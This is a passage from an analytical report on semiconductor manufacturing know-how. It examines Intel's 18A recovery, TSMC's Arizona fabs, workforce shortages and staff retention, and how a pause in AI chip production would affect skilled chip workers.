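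The difference in volume later became large. TSMC earned about $9 billion from 7-nanometer wafers in 2019, the year Intel's comparable process entered volume production. By then TSMC's engineers had seen far more wafers and many more customers' designs. But Intel's low volume was at first a result of its failure, because poor yield limited its output. Low volume may then have helped prolong the failure, as at Samsung.

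Phone orders probably helped TSMC more through their timing. New phones launch every year, which makes it worthwhile for a foundry to introduce small improvements often. By its own figures, TSMC doubled density between its 16- and 10-nanometer nodes and then raised it by a factor of 1.6 at 7-nanometer, for a 3.2-fold increase in two steps. Intel tried for a 2.7-fold increase in one. TSMC's 10-nanometer node was the leading edge for only about a year and served mostly phones, but it let engineers solve some problems before they faced the next ones.

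This version of the argument is hard to test, because Intel could have chosen smaller steps without phone customers. If it is right, it is fairly reassuring about an AI chip halt, because phone makers would still order every year and TSMC would keep the regular customers that Intel lacked. TSMC would be in danger if it responded to lower revenue by skipping nodes.

### What the recovery took

Intel sold its first 18A laptop processors around the end of 2025, about four and a half years after Gelsinger announced his plan and a decade after Krzanich first postponed 10-nanometer. Intel's current chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, report in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that 18A output rose by more than half between the first and second quarters of 2026. Intel also launched its first 18A server processor in the second quarter.

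In November Tan said 18A yield had reached 70 percent, after being "horrible" when he took over in March 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* notes that he didn't specify which kind of yield he meant and describes the figure as roughly normal for a new process at this stage. If the figure refers to the main part of Intel's laptop processor, which covers about 1.1 square centimetres, the textbook formula implies 0.32 fatal defects per square centimetre. Without spare circuits, fewer than one in ten AI processors of 8 square centimetres would work at that defect rate. Intel avoids this problem in its large server processor by assembling it from many small chips.

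Outside customers have been slower to come. Intel's foundry division brought in $5.8 billion in the second quarter, but only $293 million, or 5 percent, came from other companies. In November Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A without naming it. Stan (2026) reports in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the customer will use an improved version called 18A-P, and that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it planned to use the same version. Intel didn't explain how the two deals differ.

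The recovery has been expensive. Tan and Zinsner put Intel's capital spending in the United States between 2021 and 2026 at close to $100 billion. Intel's foundry division has also lost more than $40 billion since the start of 2022, though that figure is only a rough guide because it depends partly on the prices Intel sets for work it does for itself. The division still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although higher yields and faster production had cut the cost of each wafer, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026).

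By 2025 Intel needed outside money. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in exchange for $8.9 billion in funding that it had already awarded. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Intel received $5.7 billion of this at once and that the two sides dropped the construction and production milestones attached to that money. A shareholder lawsuit claims that officials pressed Intel into the deal. Intel raised another $23 billion by selling new shares in the third quarter of 2026, after its share price had risen sharply (Intel, 2026).

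Intel spent some of this money on machines. It had waited too long to adopt ordinary EUV, but it bought the High NA version early and now uses it in volume production of some laptop processors. Intel also rehired former employees. Natarajan returned in 2022. The engineer Wei-Jen Lo returned in 2025 after two decades at TSMC, where he had helped bring its newest nodes into production. TSMC sued him over trade secrets, and Intel denied any wrongdoing. In 2026 Seok-Hee Lee, a former chief executive of SK Hynix who had worked at Intel earlier in his career, returned to head advanced packaging.

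Intel also changed how it develops processes. Its 18A process combines two major new features, stacked-sheet transistors and power delivery through the back of the wafer. Ann Kelleher, who took charge of technology development in 2020, led a team that had learned from the 10-nanometer trouble to separate such changes. Engineers therefore tested the power wires first on wafers with older, proven transistors, so that they could tell which feature had caused a fault. Kelleher also had her teams prepare fallbacks for risky changes and rely more on equipment makers' advice.

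Intel's revenue fell by a third between 2021 and 2025, while it was developing 18A. PC sales slumped after the pandemic, AMD took customers, data-center operators spent more on AI accelerators, and Intel sold its flash-memory business. Intel's process had deteriorated earlier, when sales were growing, and it recovered during this decline. This is good evidence that a company can develop a new node through a long fall in revenue if somebody covers the losses. It is weaker evidence that volume doesn't matter, because the large improvement in 18A yield came as Intel was making many more 18A wafers.

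### The next node and AI demand

Intel's next process, 14A, depends more directly on orders. In July 2025, after a quarter with revenue of $12.9 billion, Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it couldn't find a major outside customer. A year later it committed to volume production in 2028, with risk production in the second half of 2027. Tan attributed the decision to encouraging progress with outside customers and greater demand for Intel's own products. Zinsner said in August that defects on 14A were falling at a rate Intel had not seen since its 22-nanometer process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*.

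Much of the new demand comes from AI. Intel says AI-driven businesses bring in about 70 percent of its revenue, but this appears to include laptops that can run small AI models, which people would keep buying during an AI chip halt. Intel's data-center business, whose processors work alongside AI accelerators, is a better guide to AI demand. Its revenue rose from $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later.

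If a halt returned that business to its 2025 level, Intel's quarterly revenue would fall from $16.5 billion to about $13.3 billion, close to what it was earning when it warned that it might give up 14A. PC sales would probably make up part of the loss, because a halt would make memory cheaper and Tan blames the current PC slowdown on the price and availability of memory (The Vanguard USA, *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion*, 2026). Intel also has more cash and a better process than it had in 2025. But orders for 14A are still uncertain, and a halt that began before 2028 would come before the node had earned anything.

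## TSMC's Arizona fabs and the supply of skilled people

Unlike Intel, which spent a decade repairing know-how it had lost, TSMC still has its know-how and has been transferring it since 2021 to a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where it started without a fab or trained staff. Moving leading-edge skills there was harder than the yields TSMC later claimed suggest, but easier than the early delays suggest, because the yields and the delays depended on different groups of people.

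### From announcement to production

TSMC announced in May 2020 that it would build a 5-nanometer fab in Arizona and start production in 2024. Construction began in April 2021 on a schedule that Mark Liu, then chairman, later called "aggressive", according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. In December 2022 TSMC switched the planned process to 4-nanometer, an improved version of 5-nanometer, and added a second fab to the plan. The original fab received its first machines that month.

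In July 2023 Liu told investors that production would be delayed to 2025. Gordon (2023) gives the earlier target as late 2024, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025* gives it as early 2024. The fab began mass production in the fourth quarter of 2024, within the original target year and ahead of the revised forecast. This was about three and a half years after construction started, compared with a little over two years for TSMC's first 5-nanometer fab, in Tainan, Taiwan.

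| Arizona fab | Node | State in late 2026 | Production in Taiwan | Production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometer | Running | 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometer | Installing machines | End of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Third | 2-nanometer and newer | Under construction, machines due September 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Probably 2028 or later |
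| Fourth | Not settled | Preparing the site | – | – |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the third fab's machines and the work on the fourth site. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion.

The second fab's timetable suggests that TSMC has learned how to build in Arizona. The first fab took about two years to go from the arrival of its first machines to volume production. TSMC was installing machines in the second in October 2026 and should start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. That would be about a year, close to the industry norm. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, says preparing production lines after installation can take up to a year.

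Demand also affected the schedule. TSMC postponed the second fab in January 2024, then brought it forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers urged it to hurry, as Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026. How fast the site grows therefore depends on more than the supply of skilled people.

### Builders, installers and engineers

Reports about Arizona often describe a single shortage of skilled workers, but a new fab needs three groups of people at different times.

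Construction workers put up the building and its power, water and air systems. Installers then set each machine on a base that limits vibration, weld pipes for gases and chemicals without leaving particles inside, and attach pumps and exhausts. Engineers from the equipment maker align and test the machine. The fab's own process engineers and technicians can start only after that. They run wafers and adjust the settings until the results match those of another fab.

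Liu blamed the delay on a shortage of the second group. *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (Shilov, 2023) reports that he said too few workers had the specialised expertise to install equipment in a chip plant, and that TSMC confirmed it was sending hundreds of people from Taiwan to help. A shortage of process engineers is an unlikely cause, because TSMC had already hired more than 900 people for the site by early 2023 (Manufacturing Dive), and they couldn't do much production work until the machines were connected.

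Arizona's building unions rejected Liu's explanation. They said the site's problems came from poor management and accused TSMC of using a supposed shortage to bring in cheaper foreign labour. A pipefitters' union petitioned members of Congress to block visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers. TSMC replied that these workers would stay only temporarily and would not replace any of the roughly 12,000 construction workers on the site. In December 2023 the company and the state's building trades council signed an agreement on training, safety and local hiring that still allowed for foreign specialists.

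Both sides had something to gain from their accounts. TSMC wanted visas and was applying for federal subsidies, and the unions wanted the work. The timing fits a shortage of installers, because the delay came when TSMC was fitting out the fab, and production began about a year after help arrived. But poor planning could have caused a delay at the same stage, and both explanations could be true. TSMC had not built this kind of fab in Arizona before, so managers who planned as they would in Taiwan could easily have expected too much of local contractors.

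Since then the shortage has shifted towards construction workers. In July 2026 Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, said the number available was a physical limit on expansion, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, which cites Reuters. Taiwan's planning minister said after visiting Arizona that TSMC also had trouble getting visas for overseas hires, but he didn't say what jobs the hires would do (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges*, 2026).

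A fab that already has its machines can run with few builders and installers. If these crews dispersed because of an AI chip halt, existing production would suffer little, but the industry would expand more slowly afterwards. Judging by TSMC's first Arizona fab, inexperienced crews might add about a year to a project.

### How TSMC taught the new site

TSMC began sending American engineers to Tainan in 2021, usually for 12 to 18 months. They worked beside Taiwanese engineers in a fab that was already making chips on the process they would run in Arizona. TSMC also sent experienced staff to Arizona. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

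The Arizona fab copied a 4-nanometer process that TSMC had been running in Taiwan since 2022, so engineers had already corrected the recipes through years of production. When a machine gave odd results, the staff could compare its data with data from similar machines in Taiwan and call the people who ran them. Huang said in July that the company will always start its most advanced technologies in Taiwan and transfer them abroad later.

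Arizona is scheduled to start making 3-nanometer chips nearly five years after Taiwan did. TSMC is also considering a fab in Texas that would make 2-nanometer or newer chips from 2031, six years after 2-nanometer production began in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. Some of this delay comes from construction and from Taiwan's wish to keep the newest technology at home, so it doesn't measure how long it takes to teach the staff. But it does mean that Arizona's staff have succeeded at running established nodes and have not had to develop a new one.

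They have also done little of the work that depends most on AI. Nvidia celebrated its first accelerator wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In mid-2026, TSMC was still preparing the site for its Arizona packaging plant.

The news site Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees for an article in April 2024. American engineers complained of long hours, a rigid hierarchy and training in which much of the conversation was in Chinese, while Taiwanese colleagues thought the Americans lacked dedication. Liu had answered similar complaints in June 2023 by saying that people unwilling to work shifts should not enter the industry. A year later, TSMC told The New York Times that it had trained managers to communicate better and cut back on meetings.

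In August 2024 a recruiting manager sued TSMC in a federal court in California, and a dozen current and former employees joined her that November. They claimed that the company favoured Taiwanese and other East Asian staff in hiring and promotion, and that the use of Mandarin at work excluded others. TSMC declined to discuss the case but said it hires and promotes people without regard to race or nationality. Whether or not the claims are true, language matters for tacit knowledge because people pass it on largely by talking while they work, and an engineer who can't follow a discussion of a strange defect will learn less from it.

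### Are Arizona's yields really higher?

The best-known figure for Arizona comes from Rick Cassidy, then president of TSMC's American division. He told a webinar in October 2024 that the yield, or share of usable chips, was about 4 percentage points higher in Phoenix than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg report published by Fortune (2024) and based on one participant's account. The Potomac Institute, which hosted the webinar, later repeated Bloomberg's account on its own site. This suggests that the institute thought the account was accurate, but it doesn't verify the yield.

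TSMC doesn't publish yields for individual fabs, so outsiders can't verify the claim. The comparison also depends on what each fab was making. At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, the textbook formula gives a yield of 90 percent for chips of 1 square centimetre and 86 percent for chips of 1.5 square centimetres. A fab making mostly small chips could therefore have a yield 4 points higher with the same defect rate. Cassidy was describing early production, when the site had new machines and few products.

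Huang made a more modest claim in July 2026, when he said Arizona's yield was no worse than that of TSMC's flagship fab in Taiwan. The fab had been in volume production for more than a year and a half by then, so this is better evidence, though it still comes from the company. The site made a $514 million profit in 2025, its first full year of mass production. Profit is only an indirect sign of yield because it also depends on prices and subsidies, but a fab that threw away most of its chips would have struggled to make a profit.

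Making chips in Arizona still costs more than in Taiwan, despite good yields. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to lower its company-wide gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. In an AI chip halt, TSMC might want to idle its more expensive American fabs first, although the US government and American customers would press it to keep them open.

### Could the same method rebuild a lost team?

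TSMC's Arizona project shows that a skilled organization can teach a new site to run an established node within about four years, much of which went into construction. But TSMC had plenty of people who could teach. If half of the site's 2,200 employees came from Taiwan, TSMC seconded about 1,100 people, or 1.4 percent of its staff at the end of 2023. Their absence barely affected the other fabs, whose staff could keep answering questions from Arizona.

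The same ratio would be impossible after a collapse. Rebuilding a company of TSMC's present size with one experienced employee for each newcomer would require about 45,000 experienced people. Managers could start with fewer and expand in stages. If each employee could train one newcomer in 18 months, and that newcomer could then train another, a core of 1,100 people would take about nine and a half years to grow to 90,000, and a core of 10,000 would take a little under five.

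These times are rough estimates. Someone with 18 months of practice is seldom ready to teach difficult work, so the workforce would grow more slowly. But many jobs take less time to learn, and a smaller company could make useful quantities of chips. The calculation mainly shows the value of preserving a larger core of skilled people, since keeping 9,000 more through a halt would save almost five years of rebuilding.

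The Chinese company Hongxin, founded in Wuhan in 2017, planned to make advanced chips and hired Shang-Yi Chiang, TSMC's former head of research, as its chief executive. Nikkei reported in 2020 that Hongxin and another Chinese project had hired more than 100 engineers and managers from TSMC. Hongxin ran out of money and closed without making a commercial chip. It failed mainly because of bad finances, so the case doesn't prove that its engineers lacked the necessary skills. But experienced people could not make up for the lack of a working fab, reliable suppliers and enough money.

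### TSMC has little trouble keeping people

TSMC's own figures show a company that is growing quickly and losing few employees. The table comes from TSMC's annual report for 2025.

| Staff | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 |
| Professionals, including engineers | 40,477 | 44,690 |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 |
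| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 |
| Average years of service | 8.7 | 8.9 |

In its sustainability report, TSMC gives its 2025 staff turnover as 2.9 percent overall and 5.7 percent among first-year employees. The two reports are consistent, since TSMC hired slightly more than 9,200 people and its workforce grew by 6,732, so about 2,500 must have left, or a little under 3 percent of its average workforce.

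Turnover used to be much higher. TweakTown's *TSMC struggles to keep new engineers, warns of power + water issues* reports rates of 6.8 percent overall and 17.6 percent for first-year staff, the latter from 2021. Average pay and benefits per employee rose 71 percent between 2021 and 2025, to 4.33 million Taiwan dollars (about $139,000). Better pay probably explains part of the improvement, though rivals were also recruiting unusually hard in 2021.

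Bonuses and profit sharing for TSMC's Taiwanese operations came to 206 billion Taiwan dollars in 2025, more than half of what the company spent on pay and benefits worldwide. If profits collapsed during a halt, employees in Taiwan would lose a large part of their income even if they all kept their jobs. TSMC would save money without layoffs, but its best engineers would have a reason to leave.

TSMC could afford to prevent that. Pay and benefits cost it about $12.7 billion in 2025, or a tenth of revenue. If it lost all its orders for AI data-center chips and its revenue fell to about $23 billion a quarter, the 2025 payroll would take about 14 percent of revenue. The company would have to raise basic pay or promise bonuses despite lower profits, and shareholders might object.

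A hiring freeze alone would do little harm for several years. At a turnover rate of 2.9 percent, 92 percent of the staff would remain after three years and 75 percent after ten. At the earlier rate of 6.8 percent, 81 percent would remain after three years and only half after ten. But experts in a narrow field may leave as a group, for example when a rival recruits a whole team, and an average turnover rate doesn't measure that risk.

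### What shortage forecasts are worth

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, published the most quoted forecast of a labour shortage in July 2023 with the consultancy Oxford Economics. They expected the American chip workforce to grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030, and estimated that 67,000 of the 115,000 new jobs might go unfilled. About 26,400 of the unfilled jobs would be for technicians, 27,300 for engineers, and the rest for computer scientists.

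The forecast assumes that the industry grows as planned while students keep earning relevant degrees at the current rate. It therefore makes little allowance for companies raising wages to attract people, training them in other ways or building fewer plants. It also counts chip designers, who could not run an etching machine. SIA had campaigned for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and its report called for more government spending on training and for easier immigration. The estimate may still be right, but SIA had no reason to look hard for evidence that companies could solve the problem themselves.

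A later estimate by the consultancy McKinsey put the American shortage at between 59,000 and 146,000 engineers and technicians by 2029, a range so wide that the size of the gap is very uncertain. Intel, one of the industry's largest employers, was cutting staff in the same years. Local shortages can exist alongside layoffs, since process engineers dismissed in Oregon may not want to move to Phoenix. But if the country really lacked tens of thousands of chip workers, those who were laid off should have found new jobs in the industry easily.

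Taiwan's problem is easier to measure because the future engineers have already been born. About 247,000 children were born there in 2002, and those who study for a master's degree are finishing around now. About 191,000 were born in 2009, 23 percent fewer, and they will reach that stage around 2033. Births have kept falling, from 153,820 in 2021 to 107,812 in 2025, according to TSMC, which compares the national total with the number of babies born to its employees.

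TSMC can take a larger share of each graduating class, as it has been doing, and Taiwan has let universities open semiconductor colleges with company funding. Fewer graduates will make recruiting harder for TSMC, where half the staff have master's degrees. But the shortage threatens expansion much more than it threatens existing fabs. Nearly three-quarters of the people TSMC hired in 2025 added to its workforce rather than replacing people who left. If the company stopped growing and kept its present staff turnover, it would need only about 2,600 recruits a year worldwide.

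### Who would lose their jobs in a halt?

Builders and installers would lose work first. Most are employed by contractors or equipment makers, and TSMC could stop using them by delaying some of the roughly 20 fabs it is building. TSMC would probably cut recruitment next, before it dismissed trained engineers, especially after its embarrassing reversal over layoffs in 2009.

At TSMC, the staff most exposed to a pause would be those in accelerator packaging and those hired for fabs that no longer had enough orders. TSMC could move many of them to other work. It filled 64 percent of its vacancies through internal transfers in 2025, and a technician who maintains etching machines for AI chips can do the same for phone chips. But a packaging engineer who has spent five years keeping large modules from bending would find fewer other jobs that use that experience. Specialists in HBM stacking would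 have the same difficulty.

Equipment makers such as ASML are natural employers for process engineers who leave TSMC, but they might not hire many during a halt, because their sales would fall too. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Employee Turnover Rate Soared to 17.6% in 2021*, citing unnamed industry sources, also reports that TSMC asked ASML and other partners to avoid hiring its staff. If TSMC could no longer pay some of its engineers but wanted to preserve their skills, it would do better to drop such requests, because an engineer at an equipment maker stays close to the machines and is easier to rehire than one who has left the industry.

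Chinese chipmakers would be eager to hire these engineers. They have recruited from Taiwan for more than two decades, although Taiwan now restricts this. If a worldwide halt still let fabs serve non-AI customers, Chinese firms could employ the engineers to make phone and car chips. The knowledge would survive, but in a country that Taiwan and the United States have tried to keep from acquiring it, which might give both governments a reason to subsidise idle teams.

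The time needed to replace people varies widely. Community colleges around Phoenix teach the basics of a technician's job in about two weeks, and TSMC's apprenticeships there last 18 to 24 months. Graduate engineers spent 12 to 18 months in Taiwan before working in Arizona. The judgment gained from seeing a node through the full five-to-seven-year cycle, from early experiments to mass production, takes much longer to acquire. An employee with the average 8.9 years of service has had time to see one complete cycle, but probably not two.

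TSMC bases its training on the assumption that 70 percent of learning comes from experience, 20 percent from feedback and 10 percent from courses, which is a common rule of thumb in personnel departments rather than a measurement. This assumption suggests that the company would not expect classes to replace production practice. TSMC has certified more than 16,000 employees as "buddies" who help newcomers settle in, 1,589 of them outside Taiwan. If there were few newcomers, fewer employees would get practice at teaching.

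### Would other companies gain?

A halt would ease some labor shortages. Builders of AI data centers and fabs need many of the same electricians and pipefitters, who would become easier to hire if both kinds of project slowed down. Makers of car chips, power chips and sensors could recruit engineers they had lost to higher offers from TSMC. Rapidus could hire people with recent experience of volume production if the Japanese government kept funding it. Samsung and Intel could do the same only if they had enough orders or outside funding to keep hiring.

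Such moves would spread know-how that TSMC now holds largely alone, which could make the industry less fragile. They would help less with developing the next node, because engineers who moved to older kinds of chips would lose touch with the newest process, as GlobalFoundries' researchers did.

Students might react more strongly than employees. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at American and Canadian universities that grant doctorates in the subject fell from about 16,000 in 2000 to 8,000 in 2007. Computing jobs recovered well before enrolment did. If a halt persuaded young people in Taiwan that chipmaking had no future, the effect would reach TSMC several years later, perhaps after the halt ended and the company was trying to expand again. By then, TSMC would be recruiting from smaller classes even if engineering had kept its appeal.
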